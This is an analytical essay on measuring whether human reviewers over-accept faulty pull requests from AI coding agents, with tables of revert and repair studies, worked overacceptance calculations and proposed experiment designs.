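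According to a FreeBSD notice, the project wrote a test for each of the 33 security fixes in version 3.5.0 and confirmed that each test failed on the unfixed code. Such a test is good evidence that a patch fixes its bug, and a static-analysis scan can't provide that evidence. It would not have caught the crash of 24 May, because a test of resumed transfers would have passed. Catching that crash would have required a test in which the receiver discards the data.

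## What the measures can show about reviewers

The rsync commit that caused the crash lists no separate reviewer, so the crash is weak evidence about how well people review machine-written code. Most of the field studies have the same problem, because they start from merged changes whether or not a person approved them.

| Study | What it counts | Time watched | Human baseline | Result | Only changes with a recorded human approval? |
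|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, dotnet/runtime | Merged PRs that a later revert named | Up to ten months | Other PRs in the repository | 0.6% against 0.8% | Apparently |
| Kraishan | Merged PRs whose main file later had a revert-style commit | 90 days | Human PRs, not matched by repository | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) against 11.5% | No |
| He and colleagues | Share of a company's PRs that are reverts | January 2024 to April 2026 | The company's earlier months | Slightly lower by the end | No |
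| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged PRs with a verified follow-up fix | 30 days | Human PRs, same repositories and months | 3.68% against 2.34% (odds ratio 1.62) | No |
| Xia and Miller | Added lines that a repair later changed | Up to 13 months | Human lines, same repositories | Hazard ratio 1.49 | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | Added lines that any later commit changed | To the end of 2025 | Human lines, same repositories | Hazard ratio 0.76 for human-supervised agents, 0.95 for Devin | No |
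| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Merged PRs to which SZZ traced a bug | To the end of the data | Human PRs, same repositories and periods | Slightly lower for agents | No |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Human bug fixes that came right after an AI commit | Not fixed | The agent's share of all commits | Ratios of 0.33 to 0.56 | No |
| Vibe Security Radar | Published vulnerabilities traced to AI-marked commits | May 2025 to March 2026 | None | 78 cases | No |
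| Cynthia and colleagues | Merged Python bug fixes that added a SonarQube issue | At the merge | None | 15.7% | No |

In dotnet/runtime, a person probably approved every merged agent PR, since Microsoft mentions approvals even for the twelve that drew no comments. At He and colleagues' company, 68% of PRs had some human review by the end. The other studies included whatever the projects had merged.

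### From a wrong change to a recorded fault

A study can record a wrong change only if somebody notices the fault during the observation window and the researchers connect the repair to the change. Roughly:

observed rate = w × n × k + f

Here w is the share of accepted changes that are wrong, n is the chance that somebody notices and repairs the fault in time, k is the chance that the researchers link the repair to the right change, and f is the share of accepted changes that the researchers flag by mistake.

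Suppose 10% of a project's accepted fixes are wrong, people repair 40% of the faults within 30 days, and the researchers link 60% of those repairs. The study would record 2.4%, plus any false links. Another project might have only 4% wrong fixes but quicker users and tidier records, so that people repair 75% of the faults within 30 days and the researchers link 80% of those repairs. The study would record 2.4% there too.

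Corbet's figures for Linux illustrate how small n and k can be. His first search for repairs to one version found at most 35% of the tagged repairs that eventually appeared, and only 36% of patches had a tag. If repairs were as common among untagged patches as among tagged ones, the first search found about one repair in eight. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues didn't depend on tags and may have missed far fewer repairs, but nobody has measured how many they missed.

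Comparing agents with people removes the problem only if n and k are the same for both. Suppose 6% of each group's merged changes are wrong, but within 30 days people repair 60% of the agents' faults and 40% of their own. With perfect linking and no false links, the study would record 3.6% for agents and 2.4% for people, which is almost exactly the gap that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found.

Developers may well watch agents' work more closely. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and most reported lower initial trust in AI-written PRs, although they described largely similar ways of checking them. The survey relied on self-reports and did not observe reviews.

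### Strict reviewers with worse merged code

Even a perfect measurement of w would not give the overacceptance rate, because w also depends on how many wrong changes the project receives. Suppose two projects each receive 1,000 machine-written fixes, and both accept every correct one.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fixes received | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong fixes accepted | 50 | 50 |
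| Correct fixes accepted | 900 | 500 |
| Overacceptance rate | 50% | 10% |
| Share of merged fixes that are wrong | 5.3% | 9.1% |

Project B's merged code looks worse, although its reviewers are five times stricter. A researcher who saw only the merged fixes would probably recommend that B learn from A.

The odds that a merged fix is wrong equal the odds that a proposed fix is wrong, multiplied by the overacceptance rate and divided by the share of correct fixes that reviewers accept. These odds are 100/900 × 0.5, or 0.056, for project A and 500/500 × 0.1, or 0.1, for project B.

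An odds ratio between agents and people therefore mixes the quality of their proposals with the strictness of their reviewers. Even if the 1.62 from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues reflects real faults, and reviewers accept correct changes equally often from both groups, data on merged changes alone can't separate the two. Agents might propose wrong changes at 1.62 times the human odds and face equally strict reviewers. They might propose them at 3.24 times the human odds, with reviewers accepting wrong changes from agents half as often as from people. Or they might propose them at 0.81 times the human odds, with reviewers accepting wrong changes from agents twice as often.

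### What projects rejected, and why

To calculate overacceptance, a researcher also needs to know how many wrong changes the reviewers turned away. The number of rejected PRs doesn't show this, because some are rejected for other reasons. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected agent PRs from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. They found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%, such as a failed test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or going stale. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

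Reviewers explained rejections even less often in a smaller study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025). It compared 567 Claude Code PRs with 567 human PRs by the same developers in the same repositories. Projects closed 92 of the agent PRs without merging them, 59 of them without any comment. The researchers attributed only one rejection to a change that introduced bugs or broke something.

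These results support Peralta and colleagues' argument that a rejection is poor evidence of a bad patch. A duplicate or abandoned patch can still be wrong, though, in ways that nobody checked for.

A rough calculation shows how little can be concluded from the available figures. Peralta and colleagues drew their samples from 3,620 rejected and 6,179 merged PRs. If the sample of rejected PRs is typical, about 1,290 of the 3,620 were clear failures, or about 2,490 if every unexplained rejection also involved a wrong change. For the merged PRs, one could assume that 4.1% were wrong, which is Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' 4.5% rate of verified fixes adjusted for their model's precision. One could also assume 20%, which is within Yin and colleagues' range for human bug fixes.

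| Share of merged PRs assumed wrong | Overacceptance if 1,290 wrong PRs were rejected | Overacceptance if 2,490 were |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% (about 250 PRs) | 16% | 9% |
| 20% (about 1,240 PRs) | 49% | 33% |

The true rate could lie outside even this wide range, since some of the workflow rejections may have been wrong too. Automated checks also caught some of the faults in the PRs that projects rejected. If a test had already failed, the reviewer didn't have to find the fault, so counting these PRs makes reviewers look stricter than they were.

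### How many agent PRs a person reviewed

A change that no one reviewed can't reveal a reviewer's mistake, and the records suggest that many agent PRs were never reviewed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined the 33,596 agent PRs in the curated AIDev set and found no recorded review of any kind for 61.4%. Another 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents, so about 84% had no recorded human participation. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues understate the share without human review by citing the 61.4% figure for it.

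Some of those PRs had a human reader. Duma and colleagues could not identify silent approvals, so they counted every PR without comments as unreviewed. A developer may also have read the code before opening the PR. That could help explain why the median Codex PR in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reached a decision in under an hour.

In repositories where the dataset had both agent and human PRs, people took part in similar shares of each, 30.1% of agent PRs and 30.8% of human ones. In the remaining repositories, people took part in only about 10% of agent PRs. Light review therefore seems to depend more on the project than on who wrote the change.

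Agent and human PRs did receive different kinds of attention. Among reviewed PRs in the shared repositories, people reviewed 25.2% of the human PRs without any AI reviewer, compared with 8.1% of the agent PRs. About a quarter of people's comments on agent PRs were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a style error, compared with 1.6% of their comments on human PRs.

Neither the count of instructions to agents nor the count of ordinary human reviews measures how closely anyone read the code. An instruction can follow careful reading, since a developer has to find a fault before asking an agent to correct it, but Duma and colleagues' category for ordinary human review includes comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

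Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged PRs. In 79.1% of them, including 165 of the 167 Codex PRs, they saw no feedback that led to a revision and no commits by a reviewer. They describe their dataset as human-reviewed, but their filter seems to have removed only PRs on which bots alone had commented. The dataset still contains all 2,834 merged Codex PRs that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted at the same star threshold, although Kraishan found review records for only about one in twenty Codex PRs.

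When people do review AI-written code, they may do more work than usual. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the first versions were worse.

### Faults corrected before the merge

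Review can also succeed without a rejection, when somebody corrects the change before merging it. Watanabe and colleagues found that 45.1% of the merged Claude Code PRs and 41.5% of the merged human PRs had further commits after the first version. The difference was not statistically significant.

Of the 214 revised agent PRs, 102 (21% of all merged agent PRs) received at least one bug fix before the merge. In one case, when a file operation failed, the agent's code printed a warning and kept running, which risked damaging data. A later commit made the program stop instead.

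Studies of merged code miss the faults that reviewers caught earlier. Suppose a team finds and corrects nine of every ten faults in an agent's PRs before merging. A researcher who looks for later repairs can see only the tenth fault and may conclude that the team reviews badly.

Counting such corrections as catches would lower the estimates of overacceptance above. If reviewers had corrected faults in 21% of the merged PRs in the repositories Peralta and colleagues studied, the estimated range would fall from 9% to 49% to about 6% to 32%. But 21% is probably too high, because Peralta and colleagues saw reviewers involved in only 15.4% of the merged PRs they read, and not always to correct a fault.

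Reviewers may not have prompted all of Watanabe and colleagues' corrections either. The study counted any merged PR with more than one commit as revised, so some fixes may have been made before anyone else looked at the code. Claude co-authored commits in 41.1% of the revised PRs, and the commit record doesn't show whether a person had pointed out the problem.

### Whether the reviewer could have seen the fault

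Before calling a human reviewer's approval of a faulty change a mistake, a researcher needs to ask what the reviewer could have known.

In the Linux patch that dropped the `__read_mostly` marker, the missing word was visible in the change itself and the maintainer knew what it did, so he fairly clearly missed something he could have caught. The problem in the pytest change was harder to catch, because a reviewer had to know that conda environments lack the standard marker file. In some of the bugs that Kondo and colleagues studied, the first change was harmless until a later one used the code in a new way, which no reviewer of the first change could have tested for.

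Reviewers also knowingly accept faults. Watanabe and colleagues describe an agent PR in the Coder project that broke the build because a code-checking tool didn't work with a newer version of Go. Before the merge, somebody reduced the number of checks and let the build continue even when they failed, with a full repair planned for a later update. If that repair arrived within 30 days, a search for follow-up fixes could count the PR as faulty, even though the developers knew about the problem when they accepted it.

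AI reviewers also sometimes notice a defect and still accept the change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave Claude models patches that the researchers had already labelled right or wrong. In one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. This rate may not hold for people, but a study of human reviewers would need to record their reasons as well as their decisions to detect the same problem. A reviewer who misses a defect may need better tools or more time, while one who sees it and approves anyway may need a clearer rule about what blocks a merge.

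### Different tasks and hidden AI work

The tasks developers give to agents affect both the number of wrong proposals and the chance that anyone notices them. Watanabe and colleagues' comparison of agent and human PRs is useful because the same developers opened both. Bug fixes made up about 31% of each group, but 18.8% of the agent PRs involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones. Refactoring and documentation were also more common among the agent PRs.

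Faults in tests and documentation are less urgent, so if agents' merged PRs change these more often, they can need fewer quick repairs even when just as many are wrong. Comparing agents and people only on bug fixes would remove part of this difference. The fixes would still need to be matched by difficulty, because a developer may give the agent a simple crash to fix and keep an intermittent one.

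The human baseline may also include PRs created by bots or AI agents. Duma and colleagues found 1,044 of these among AIDev's human PRs, about 16% of the total, and removed them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues drew their human group from the same list and don't describe removing any. If 16% of that group were agent PRs with the agents' rate of verified fixes, the rate for people would be about 2.1% instead of 2.34%. Agent PRs would then need fixes about 1.8 times as often as human ones, rather than 1.6 times.

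The correction could also have the opposite effect, because some of the removed PRs came from ordinary bots. If those PRs seldom need a fix, counting them as people's work makes people look more reliable than they are. Neither adjustment accounts for unmarked AI help in people's own PRs, and that help probably narrows the measured gap between agents and people.

### Low revert rates as reassurance

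The most reassuring evidence comes from dotnet/runtime. Millions of programs depend on that code, its maintainers know it well, and people would soon notice a change that broke something common. Yet maintainers reverted only 0.6% of the merged agent PRs, a rate no higher than for other PRs. The software company was a less careful setting, but its share of reverts did not rise even as output per developer doubled and human review became less common.

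The search for follow-up fixes also found few confirmed mistakes, as about 95% of merged agent PRs had no verified fix within 30 days. If a fifth of that 95% were wrong, the developers and researchers together must have missed about four in five of the faulty PRs.

Corbet's experience with Linux suggests that they could have missed that many. Still, faults that go unnoticed for a month are unlikely to stop a program from starting or delete its users' files. The low rates are therefore good evidence that well-run projects seldom accept machine-written changes that cause serious and obvious damage. They are much weaker evidence about incomplete fixes, failures on unusual inputs and security holes, which can stay hidden long after a study ends.

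### Extra repairs as a sign of weak review

The opposite case rests on what happens to agent code after the merge. In Xia and Miller's data, agent lines needed more repairs than human lines, although the overall rate of change was similar. If agents simply worked on code that changes more often, other kinds of change should have been more frequent too. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found more repairs to agent code, and projects that merged more PRs without review tended to need more work on agent code.

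Xia and Miller also have evidence that doesn't depend on whether or when people notice a fault, or on whether researchers can trace it. They scanned the changed files before and after every commit with Semgrep, which searches source code for security weaknesses. Its warnings aren't proven defects, but agent commits added 1.14 times as many per line of source code as human commits, and 1.51 times as many of the most severe kind. A separate scan of the outside packages that projects use found 1.10 times as many known vulnerabilities per line of dependency files.

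If agents propose more faulty changes than people do, reviewers have to be stricter with agents to keep the merged code equally sound. The excess of repairs suggests that review doesn't catch all the extra faults, at least in projects like those Xia and Miller studied.

The extra repairs are better evidence that agents propose more faulty changes than that people review those changes carelessly. In Watanabe and colleagues' data, projects merged 83.8% of the agent PRs and 91.0% of the human PRs by the same developers. In Duma and colleagues' shared repositories, people took part in agent and human PRs equally often. Neither result suggests that reviewers are more lenient with agents. Some of the faulty changes probably had no reviewer at all.

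### Studies that would measure reviewer error

A modest improvement would be to study only changes a person had approved. The researcher would select bug fixes by agents with a recorded human approval after the last commit, match them with human fixes of similar difficulty from the same project, and follow both for at least a year. She would then read each later repair and decide whether the fault was visible in the approved change. This would separate reviewers' mistakes from unreviewed merges and from faults that nobody could have foreseen.

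The results would still depend on which changes people choose to review. Nachuma and Zibran found that, among the factors they tested, having at least one review correlated most strongly with merging, and they suggest that reviewers put effort into changes that already look viable. Approved PRs might therefore contain fewer faults than unreviewed ones even if the reviewers found nothing. The study would also leave out the wrong changes that reviewers rejected, so it could measure the share of approved changes that were wrong but not the overacceptance rate.

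A blind second review could measure the missing overacceptance rate directly, without waiting for users to complain. The researcher would draw random samples of both accepted and rejected agent fixes and remove the author's name and the original decision. Experienced developers would get the bug report, the code and enough time to run it, then judge whether each fix was correct. The researcher would calculate the rate by scaling the results up to all accepted and rejected fixes.

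Such a study need not be large. If 10% of the accepted fixes were wrong, a random sample of 400 would give a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 13%, assuming the second reviewers made no errors. Most of the effort would go into judging each fix properly. Google did a similar check of FlowAgent's fixes before the launch, but it covered proposed fixes rather than ones developers had accepted.

The researcher would also have to decide in advance what counts as wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, the AI reviewers rejected correct patches 27 times. In 18 of those cases, the reviewers pointed to a real defect that the project's official fix shared. A reviewer who rejects such a patch may be right about the code, even though the decision is an error according to the answer key.

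Planting known faults would give researchers a more reliable record of which code is defective. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes inserting defects and vulnerabilities into realistic PRs, and separately suggests hiding which model wrote the code and changing names and formatting without altering what the code does. The proposals concern AI reviewers, but researchers could use the same materials with people. Labeling the code as AI-written for half of the reviewers would also test whether the label makes them more careful, as the Linux maintainer believed it would have made him. *Plausible Is Not Enough* calls for related experiments on how a named owner, human-checked tests and information about a change's origin affect approval. Reviewers who know they are in an experiment may read more closely than usual, though, so the results would probably understate their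 everyday errors.

Researchers can use changes in a project's review rules to study ordinary work. Suppose a company starts requiring human approval for every agent PR in a randomly chosen half of its repositories. If it later checks samples of accepted and rejected changes from both halves, it can estimate how many wrong merges the rule prevents and how many good changes it delays. The software company's history provides weaker evidence than this experiment would, because human review declined while AI use, output and automated review all rose, so nobody can separate their effects.

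Companies can run such trials during real reviews. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports randomised trials of a tool that wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments. In the first, from 17 October to 21 November 2024, reviews took longer in the group that had the AI patches, apparently because reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches as well as the original code. The slowdown disappeared after the team collapsed the patches on reviewers' screens but left them visible to the code's authors. The trials measured reviewers' time. To measure reviewer error with the same design, a company would also have to check the accepted and rejected patches for faults.
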